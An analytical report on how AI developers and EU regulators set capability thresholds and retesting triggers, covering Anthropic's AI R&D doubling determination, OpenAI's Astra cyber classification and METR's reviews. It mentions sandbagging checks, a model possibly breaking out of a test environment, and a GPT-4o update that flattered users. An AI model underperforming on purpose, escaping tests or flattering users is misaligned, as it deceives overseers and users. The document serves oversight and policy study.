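Anthropic attributes its cutoffs of 5 and 2.8 to its "threat analysis". The system card does not give the number of attempts, the chances of success or the deaths Anthropic assumed, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation. Anthropic admits that it isn't sure how uplift in a trial translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates come from a probabilistic model. It argues that the cutoffs are conservative because real attackers also need materials, persistence and practical skill, none of which a written trial tests.

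That argument holds only if a model helps people more with a written plan than with an attack, and the scores don't establish this. Every participant made at least one critical mistake, so perhaps none of the plans would have worked. But if the average score were the chance of getting each of five stages right, a rise from 25% to 63% would make success at all five about 100 times as likely. The ratio of average scores could therefore greatly overstate or understate the real uplift.

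Anthropic also used a more cautious format, with two cutoffs, for two tests in which the model worked through long virology tasks by itself. A score below 50% counted as ruling out the capability, a score above 80% counted as evidence for it, and anything in between required further evaluation. With five attempts allowed, Opus 4 scored 83% on one test and 72% on the other, while Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%. The middle range is a good idea because the developer doesn't have to treat 49% and 51% as opposite findings. Anthropic then has to decide what the further evaluation must show, and for Sonnet 4 it relied on the evidence as a whole.

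Despite these weaknesses, Anthropic disclosed more than its competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind. It left out OpenAI's 2024 study, presumably because of the study's age.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tries to give itself time to prepare. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) sets capability thresholds called critical capability levels. To define one, Google identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then the smallest set of capabilities the model would need to do so. Google DeepMind (2024) described the same method.

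Google then sets an alert threshold below the critical level, which should warn it that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. In an invented example, a model would reach the critical level at a score of 60 on some test. If models gain at most 8 points between assessments, and the test has a margin of error of 4, the alert threshold should be no higher than

60 − 8 − 4 = 48

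The faster models improve, the lower the alert threshold has to be. Google may lower its alert thresholds or run its tests more often if progress is too quick for the buffer. But it doesn't publish numbers for these thresholds in its framework, and they may depend on expert opinion as well as scores.

In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cybersecurity. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman et al., 2025) quotes the model card, in which Google thought it possible that revisions "in the next few months" would reach the critical level. Google said it had sped up its work on safeguards and was putting a response plan in place. The alert therefore prompted Google to act before it believed any model was dangerous enough to require action.

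In 2025, Google defined the capability as help with major cyberattacks that would cut their cost by a factor of ten or more. Its current definition has no such figure. An outsider could at least have tried to apply the earlier definition by estimating the cost of an attack with and without Gemini.

When a model passes an alert threshold, Google may also move the threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This can be reasonable, because a warning can come too early to be useful. But Google makes this decision after seeing the result, and a threshold that moves whenever a model reaches it gives no warning. The practice would be easier to trust if Google wrote a rule in advance for when to move the threshold.

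Google measures uplift from a baseline without generative AI, and for Opus 4, Anthropic measured it from the tools available in 2023. Both baselines are fixed, which guards against gradual drift. However, when Google decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it may take into account that other companies' models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. Koessler and colleagues warn that reasoning like this could lead each company to behave recklessly because it expects the others to. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a similar exception, but OpenAI would first confirm that another developer had changed the risk, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective.

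### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI sets thresholds only for capabilities that could cause plausible, measurable, and severe harm. The harm must also be new and either too sudden or too permanent to deal with afterwards. Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement meet these criteria.

A model that reaches the High level needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, because it could do harm before deployment, for instance if someone stole it or if it broke out of a test environment and attacked other systems on its own. An internal group of safety leaders reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides.

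There are no score cutoffs in this process. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, the framework says almost nothing about the evaluations, and readers have to look for them in the system cards. The thresholds themselves are verbal. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human intervention.
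- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish when someone gives it only a general goal.

When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out this level for Astra, it relied on internal evaluations from the previous few days and on expert assessments, but gave no scores. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, the assessment was preliminary and OpenAI had not yet classified the model. Even so, OpenAI tightened security, paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements, and began monitoring the model's reasoning for signs of risky behaviour.

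By 1 September, OpenAI had more evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. But those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. They were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Astra took control far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process.

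OpenAI also ran expert-led assessments. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer. The attack only required a user to open a file. Astra also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary account full control. OpenAI concluded that "all together" the evidence met the Critical threshold.

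These results are much more convincing than a quiz score, because finding and exploiting unknown flaws is the ability that the threshold describes. OpenAI still had to use judgement, because the threshold requires success in "many" critical systems, and the expert assessments that OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI chose the more cautious classification, against its commercial interest. But if it had rated Astra only High on the same evidence, no outsider could have shown that it had broken its own rules.

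OpenAI had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February, so it took about seven months to go from one level to the next. Constantin estimates that the new monitoring that comes with the classification adds about 20% in computing overhead.

### When models outgrow rule-out tests

OpenAI and Anthropic both acted because they could no longer rule a capability out. Developers used to rule capabilities out with cheap tests, which work well while models are weak. A low score on these tests is strong evidence that a model lacks the capability, but a high score is only weak evidence that it has it.

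Suppose that 99% of dangerous models score above a cutoff, and so do 20% of harmless ones. A score above the cutoff then multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by about five. A few years later, models have improved in general, and 95% of harmless ones also exceed the cutoff. A score above it now raises the odds by only about 4%. A score below the cutoff would still be reassuring, but hardly any new model gets one.

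Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4 card that it already considered the virology test saturated, and that even an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had exceeded the experts' 22.1%. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks, Anthropic's cutoff was human-level performance on all four tasks it selected. Opus 4 reached that level on three but fell well short on the fourth, interpreting figures in scientific papers. The model therefore stayed below the cutoff only because it was bad at reading figures, which may have little to do with its ability to help an attacker.

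Rule-out tests also assume that the model is performing as well as it can. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator thezvi quotes Anthropic's description of how it checked for deliberate underperformance in its tests of dangerous capabilities. Another model graded a random sample of 1,000 transcripts, and researchers reviewed the suspicious ones. They found no explicit cases, but Anthropic conceded that subtle ones could easily escape such a check. thezvi would rather compare a model's dangerous skills with related harmless ones, and look more closely at a model that excels at ordinary molecular biology but fails whenever the subject is a pathogen.

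Developers can replace a saturated test with a harder one, as OpenAI did with its 20 recent flaws, but this takes effort, and the new test will also saturate if models keep improving. They can also run more trials with people or ask specialists to probe the model. When Deloitte specialists questioned Opus 4 over three days, Anthropic asked for a detailed report on whether releasing the model without ASL-3 protections would meaningfully increase the risk, and set no fixed cutoff.

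Anthropic used tests, expert judgement and a survey of its own staff to assess whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. Staff use a model every day on long, messy projects that are hard to turn into a benchmark, so they may notice abilities and weaknesses that tests miss. But they also work for the company that wants to release the model, and they may misjudge how much it helps them. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the later Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic did not take a roughly fourfold productivity gain to mean that research was progressing four times as fast. Some early claims of large gains from AI also did not hold up when Anthropic investigated them.

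Outside testers can provide a check on the developer's staff. Two research organisations, METR and Epoch AI, gave Mythos Preview a machine-learning problem with an unpublished solution, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. But the testers had very little time, so the model may be more capable than they could show. The UK's AI Security Institute had only three working days with an early version of Opus 4.6. thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4.6 under ASL-3, but thought the process behind the decision was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for a more capable successor.

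Another replacement is to compare a new model with one already assessed. Anthropic reasons in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose very low alignment risk, and shows no new worrying tendencies. This saves work, but any mistake about Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5.

Developers could pre-register this kind of judgement too. Before surveying staff about whether a model has a capability, a developer could publish the questions, which staff it will ask, and how many must say yes for it to add safeguards. For example, it could ask 20 researchers anonymously and add safeguards if at least three say yes.

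## Anthropic's threshold for a doubling in the pace of AI progress

Most published capability thresholds are verbal, but Anthropic has a numerical one for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic reaches it when its models improve at twice the normal pace. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez explains the worry that each model will help build the next one sooner, in a loop known as recursive self-improvement (RSI). This would leave less and less time to check that a model is safe before it helps build its successor.

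On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a document for investors that it had met the threshold. Three months earlier, it had estimated the acceleration at less than twofold. In between, researchers who had seen much of the same internal data disagreed about whether the pace had doubled.

### What counts as a doubling

Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, defines a doubling as "as much progress in one year as one would see ..." (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Anthropic compares its pace with two baselines, the progress it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has observed without such help. Automated research or engineering, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater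 acceleration if it continues.

A model could also meet the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic wrote in November that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not seem close to that. The pace of progress could double much earlier, because people with a good AI assistant can speed up research that no model could do alone.

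Anthropic adds in the policy that a doubled pace "is not the same idea" as doubled productivity among researchers. An invented formula shows why. Suppose that progress depends equally on research effort and on the computing power available for experiments:

pace = √(research effort × computing power)

If AI doubles the researchers' productivity and computing power stays the same, the pace of progress rises by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. The researchers would have to become four times as productive to double the pace.

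Productivity figures at Anthropic are much higher than any estimate of the company's pace of progress. In the second quarter of 2026, its staff merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output, provided the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR, the non-profit evaluator, disagree. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. With the formula above, that would make progress about 3.5 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave the poll answers very little weight because staff put little effort into them and one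 person's gain does not carry over to the whole company.

Anthropic also tracks how much of its AI research Claude leads. Rodriguez puts the share at almost none early in 2026 and about a quarter by August, with people still supervising. This index measures who leads the research, while the threshold concerns how fast the company advances. The index could rise without any change in pace if Claude led projects at the same speed as people had, and the pace could double while people still led every project.

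### Measuring the pace

METR had unusual access to the data needed to judge the threshold. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

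The main public indicator is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR fitted one growth rate to Anthropic's models from before October 2025 and another to its models since then. The newer rate is 1.9 times the older one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to passages thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

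The result depends on which models go into the calculation and how the analyst treats them.

| Calculation | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| With a one-off jump for a larger training run | 1.4 times |
| Range across METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

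The 1.7 figure comes from the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October. An outsider who tested only released models would therefore measure less acceleration.

METR offers two explanations for the 1.4 it found with all developers' models. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, making later growth look too fast, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. The other 1.4 comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose objection Rodriguez describes. One of the Mythos models came from a much bigger training run, and such runs usually bring a single jump in ability. Allowing for that jump makes the underlying trend less steep.

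Ord's objection to the benchmark trend is fair. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic redacted. That may be true, but outsiders can't check whether the redacted evidence is better. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, partly checked METR's result using public data. He expected to cast doubt on it but ended up convinced.

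Even the main estimate does not settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2. Neither Anthropic nor a critic could prove its case from the benchmark trend, so who bears the burden of proof matters more here than a slightly more precise estimate. The burden should fall on the developer, as it does on the drug company in a non-inferiority trial.

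The baseline matters as much. METR mainly compares the pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy also refers to the fastest extended progress without AI. Suppose an index rose by 10 points a year on average before the change and by 13 points a year in its best sustained stretch, and rises by 19 now. The current pace is 1.9 times the average but only about 1.5 times the best stretch. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look faster by comparison.

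The baseline will also become harder to observe. Anthropic's researchers now use AI in most of their work, so the company collects almost no new data on how fast it would progress without AI. Each year the comparison will rely more on old data or guesswork.

Finally, the index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as coding problems, and messier work may not have sped up as much. The index could also understate the acceleration. Rodriguez points out that mathematics scores have not accelerated much even as AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians couldn't solve for decades.

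### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

After considering other possible causes, METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this estimate very uncertain.

Computing power is one possible explanation for the faster progress. Anthropic uses more of it every year, but the old trend already included that growth, so only a faster increase could explain the acceleration. METR had detailed figures for training and is confident that there was no such increase. It could also examine headcount and which staff had contributed which advances. A wave of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration in late 2025, but METR did not think these could explain why it lasted.

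The trend steepened at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours on its own, which also suggests that AI was a cause. Researchers told METR that Claude had sped up work in their areas, and one described finding promising directions because people can "spam 10 ideas at Claude". None of this is strong evidence alone. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had randomly withheld its newest model from some projects for a few weeks, although that would measure the speed of individual projects rather than of the whole company.

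It is worth working out what 80% would mean. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, the acceleration is 0.9, and AI's share of it is

0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

Without AI, the pace would then be 1.9 − 0.72 = 1.18 times the old pace. Progress with AI is therefore 1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6 times as fast as it would be today without AI.

So AI accounts for most of the acceleration but has not doubled the pace by itself. Whether this meets the threshold depends on the baseline. If Anthropic compares today's pace with the pace before October 2025, the increase is close to a doubling, and 80% is surely a "substantial part" of it. If Anthropic compares today's pace with what it would achieve today without AI, the increase is well short of a doubling, which would require 2 × 1.18 = 2.36 times the old pace. The policy's first baseline seems closer to the second comparison, but that would make the condition about AI's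 share almost redundant, because AI would by definition account for the whole difference. Anthropic could remove the ambiguity by publishing a worked example.

Anthropic was fairly confident in August that the speed-up in 2025 came from causes other than AI, but it also thought that its models had been a key factor in keeping the faster trend going. If people produced the first part of the acceleration without much help from AI, that period arguably counts as fast progress without AI, which would raise the baseline and make the threshold harder to reach.

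### From the February report to the November filing

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion, though METR agreed with it, partly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR found that the staff survey was too small, that its answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

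Anthropic then revised its policy, and its August report lists an "updated threshold for automation of AI R&D" among the changes since February. The doubling route covers the kind of acceleration that METR thought Anthropic had overlooked. But Anthropic applied different wording in February and August, so two findings of "not crossed" do not show that nothing changed. By METR's dating, the acceleration had also been under way for months when Anthropic revised the threshold. A drug trial sponsor that changed its endpoint at that stage would have to show that the early data had not influenced the new endpoint.

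The August report came out on the 14th and covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says it did so with noticeably less conviction than before, because its best task-based tests had saturated. With those tests no longer useful, the rating depended more on the estimate of pace. Anthropic said publicly that its leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2".

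The private version was less reassuring. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought that figure more likely to be too high than too low. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

"Less than a factor of 2" was therefore true, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.2. The figure of 1.97 is only 1.5% below the threshold, and nobody can measure the pace of progress that precisely. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. That seems right, and a range would have been better still.

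Anthropic's next two estimates of the speed-up were 1.5 times or more, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, and then 1.7 times, in the card for Haiku 5.5. On 26 October it filed the first public version of its prospectus, the document that describes a company and its risks to potential shareholders. In it, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after the fact. On 2 November it amended this passage to admit that this had already happened, and added that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

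METR published two documents on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed what it called Anthropic's "early warning threshold". Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. The second document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), contains the newer estimates. After reading it alongside the policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. These views are compatible, since three more months had passed and two more models had finished training.

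In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later it filed the second amendment, which declared the threshold met "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The amendment also removed a sentence that said Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

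The two positions don't contradict each other, because the card covers one model and the filing covers the whole company's direction. Still, a reader who saw only the card would have misunderstood Anthropic's position. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

### Should a forecast count?

The determination is possible because the policy applies when Anthropic will "observe or expect" a doubling. There is good reason to include "expect", because Anthropic concedes in the filing that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. By the time a new model scores well on a benchmark, the research that produced it is over.

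An invented example shows how long the delay can be. A developer's index normally rises by 1 point a month. The pace doubles to 2 points a month, but individual models typically score about 2 points above or below the trend. The developer tests a new model every two months and looks for a steeper slope at the 5% significance level. It has a 72% chance of detecting the change with four models, which span six months, and a 94% chance with five, which span eight. By the eighth month, it has made sixteen months of progress at the old pace. If it needs half a year to improve its security, it should start well before the trend is statistically clear.

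Google's alert thresholds serve a similar purpose but rely on a score below the critical level instead of a forecast. Anthropic's approach is more flexible but much harder to check. In the filing, Anthropic does not name the future models behind its forecast or give a size or date for the acceleration.

The word "expect" needs a time limit to have a definite meaning. Suppose the pace is now 1.5 times the baseline and the multiple is rising by 0.1 a month, so the developer expects a doubling in five months. The developer has met the threshold if the rule covers the next six months, but not if it covers only the next three. Without a time limit, a developer that expects a doubling at any time in the future has already met it. The rule also needs a probability, because one manager may say "expect" when a doubling seems 51% likely and another only when it seems 90% likely.

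METR's findings give the forecast some support. METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would stop further progress in the next 12 months, though it changed its view of these bottlenecks several times and is not confident in it. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from the share of research that Claude leads. He expects Claude to lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and thinks near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. His projection is more relevant to the replacement route than to the pace of progress, and it assumes that the hardest tasks will be automated as quickly as the first ones were.

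The public cannot examine Anthropic's own forecasts for future models, which were among the material METR could not share. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose its overall conclusions, whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether its findings depended on redacted material. METR admits that the public has to trust its judgement more than it should have to on a question this serious.

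Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a strong argument for hiding how Anthropic achieves its speed-up, but a weaker one for hiding a forecast of a benchmark score, from which a rival would learn very little about method.

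Anthropic could protect the commercial value of its forecasts by recording them now, giving a sealed copy to METR and publishing them after a year, when most of that value will have gone. The forecasts would get no immediate scrutiny, but Anthropic would know that outsiders could later compare them with what happened.

Outside checks are especially useful here because Anthropic's incentives are mixed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi writes that the company's core business plan is to "close the loop", so that AI improves AI, and that it tells investors it will lose to rivals if it fails. A warning that its research is about to accelerate is therefore also good news for investors. But crossing the threshold brings demands for expensive security. It is hard to tell which way these incentives bias the forecast, and the effect may differ before and after the shares go on sale.

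### What followed

In the filing of 10 November, Anthropic wrote that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications". It promised further reports.

The policy describes what Anthropic plans to do at this point. Anthropic aims to have "eyes on everything", which means recording all critical AI development and using AI to look for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by insiders, human or AI. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of whether its models have harmful aims, partly by examining their internal workings. Its own testing should find more ways around its safeguards than are found by all the participants in its established bug-bounty programmes, which offer rewards for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic plans to describe its progress in risk reports, with outside review.

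These are plans, and missing one would not automatically stop a release. Anthropic sets out stricter measures for the whole industry but says that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Well before the determination, thezvi objected to this in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that the policy contains no real commitments and leaves Anthropic to judge whether its own case for safety is good enough. The lack of an automatic consequence weakens the threshold more than any doubt about numerical precision. A company that misses the margin in a clinical trial faces a consequence it cannot waive, whereas Anthropic met its threshold and then had to work out what that implied.

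The lack of an automatic penalty does make it easier for a developer to admit that it has met a threshold. Anthropic declared that it had met this one while the data were still ambiguous, and it had let METR examine evidence that could embarrass it. A developer that faced an automatic halt at 2.0 would have had a strong incentive to keep arriving at estimates just below it, such as 1.97.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had expected an acceleration of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, reacted to the speed-up by saying he had been seriously wrong. Rodriguez wants Anthropic to keep to its plans, including security that could stop the world's best-resourced hackers. thezvi thinks Congress should obtain the unredacted report, and endorses Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic.

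McCandlish had promised on 5 November, before the determination, that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including its position relative to the policy and new steps on safety and security. For the threshold to be usable again, Anthropic would have to state in that analysis the baseline, the period the forecast covers and the probability that counts as "expect". It should also name the next multiple at which it would do more, since a threshold set at double the pace gives no further guidance once the pace has tripled.

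## How much a model must change before it is tested again

The faster a developer's models improve, the sooner its test results go out of date. But full tests are slow. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic aimed to finish a round within about a month, and a developer can update a model several times in that period. OpenAI noted in 2025 that it could improve its models more often than before, sometimes without a major training run. No developer can repeat every test after every update, so each one needs a re-testing trigger, a stated amount of model change or elapsed time after which it must test again.

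The size of an update is a poor guide to its effect. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas.

Two invented cases show what a good trigger for retesting has to do. A company trains a model with 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the model complies with 4% of harmful requests. In the first case, someone fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a small set of examples) so that it stops refusing. This takes 10²⁰ operations, a millionth of the original training. The model is no more capable, but it now complies with 90% of harmful requests. In the second case, the company uses another 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the original amount, on training that barely changes any score, including the rate of harmful answers. A good trigger would require new tests after the small fine-tune but not after the large run.

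A trigger can measure what went into an update, how much time has passed, or how the model behaves on a short screening test.

### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required it to repeat its tests every three months. The company finished one round three days late, which gave staff time to get better performance out of the models. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests.

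The new policy had two triggers. Anthropic would first check whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full tests. It was if either condition held:

- Its effective compute had risen fourfold or more, as measured by automated tests in areas relevant to the risks.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated.

The company's responsible scaling officer could also call for full tests at any time. Otherwise, no further testing was necessary.

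Effective compute expresses a gain in performance as the extra training compute that would have produced it. If a new model does as well on the relevant tasks as the old one would have done with four times the training compute, effective compute has risen fourfold. That increase could come from doubling both the computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms. Despite its name, this trigger measures performance, so the large run would rightly not set it off. Anthropic called how to calculate effective compute an open research question.

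It would also ignore a cheap fine-tune that removes refusals, because this does not make a model more capable. That gap matters less than it seems, because Anthropic ran its capability tests on versions without safety training, so the results already covered the possibility that someone might remove the refusals. Anthropic assessed safeguards separately, and admitted that they might be unable to pass if it released a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or let untrusted users fine-tune it without moderation.

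How often would the fourfold trigger have applied? An example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has effective compute growing ninefold a year. At that rate, a fourfold rise takes

12 × ln 4 / ln 9 = 7.6 months

and the six-month limit comes first. If progress doubles in pace, so that effective compute grows 81-fold a year, a fourfold rise takes only 3.8 months. A trigger based on performance keeps up with such an acceleration, while a fixed interval does not. Anthropic used calendar time for fine-tuning only because it had no way to measure those improvements.

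*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objected that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed, and asked for full tests at least every six months. The request was fair because a deadline that nobody has to check can slip. However, more frequent tests would not have helped much if they were no better than the earlier ones. An Anthropic employee who replied to the critique conceded that those tests had measured performance well below the models' best, but argued that this was safe because the models were so far below the thresholds.

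How much a model can change before it needs another test also depends on how far below a capability threshold it was at the last one. A model just below the threshold could cross it long before its effective compute grows fourfold. Anthropic's first policy therefore included a sixfold buffer, but the company later admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish that buffer, and that it could not predict buffers with confidence. The 2024 policy instead allowed the responsible scaling officer to limit further training of a model that had only just stayed below a threshold.

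Anthropic replaced these triggers when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under version 3.4, of July 2026, it publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. For a model in internal use, the deadline is 30 days after Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. These rules cover more than the old ones, because a risk can grow without a rise in capability. However, Anthropic does not define "significantly" with a number, so an outsider could not show that it had missed a trigger.

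### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other developers also began with numerical thresholds. In its first framework, of December 2023, OpenAI promised new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it doubles in 3.8 months and rises sixfold in 9.8. This gap suggests that all three companies relied on rough judgement.

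OpenAI dropped its multiple in the April 2025 framework and now relies on a growing set of automated tests that it can run on frequent updates, with occasional "deep dives" by experts to check that those tests measure the right things. The framework also covers small updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. It covers changes in how OpenAI offers a model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if the earlier assessment no longer applies as a result. The last provision is sensible because OpenAI has to consider the risks of cheap fine-tuning before anyone can attempt it.

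The interval between tests should depend on how close a model is to danger and how fast it is getting closer. Google follows this principle in that it may test more often when models improve too quickly for its alert thresholds, though Google itself decides what counts as too quick.

### The European one-third guideline

European regulators use a numerical threshold for a different purpose, which is to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the legal duties of a provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens when the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. The duties then cover only the modification, such as documenting the changes and the new training data. The threshold comes from a July 2025 guideline that is not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on it.

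Compute is an attractive measure because companies can estimate it fairly easily. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission also uses compute to define these models, though it concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for what they can do. As a trigger for safety testing, the one-third limit would get both invented cases wrong if an outside company did the work, because the small fine-tune would fall far below the limit and the large run would exceed it. But the Commission chose a high limit so that most companies that adapt models would have no extra duties.

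If a company doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the limit depends on the type of model, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. It is one third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, the EU's category for the most powerful models, and one third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. For the invented model, which took 10²⁶ operations, the systemic-risk limit is a tenth of the normal one.

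The guideline does not apply to the original developer. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, explains that the developer's own later training always counts as part of the same model, however much compute it uses. For models with systemic risk, the EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 covers this case, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the law.

Under the Code, a developer gives the EU's AI Office a model report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report when it has reason to believe that this justification no longer holds. Such reasons include further training that materially changes what the model can do or tends to do, access to new tools, and serious incidents. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the reports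 for its most capable models at least every six months, unless a model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

The Code also has lighter rules for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or been on the market before the Code came out. The lighter rules apply only if the developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and knows of no difference in its abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant short benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error".

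Without that margin, a new model exactly as capable as the reference would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring no higher on all of ten benchmarks, assuming the noise on each is independent. But a generous margin could let a clearly more capable model pass. The Code doesn't specify the margin's size, so developers should set it in advance, as with any equivalence margin.

These rules handle both invented cases correctly. The cheap fine-tune has the same capability scores as the original, but its developer knows the safeguards are gone. The model from the large run could qualify as similarly safe.

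### Measuring the change in behaviour

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (2025) proposes measuring the change in a model's behaviour directly to decide when a modified model differs enough from the original to count as a new model in law. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but it does not represent the Commission's position.

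Their preferred method gives each version a capability profile, with one level for each of four broad areas of ability. The distance between two versions is the sum of the differences:

distance = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + |a₄ − b₄|

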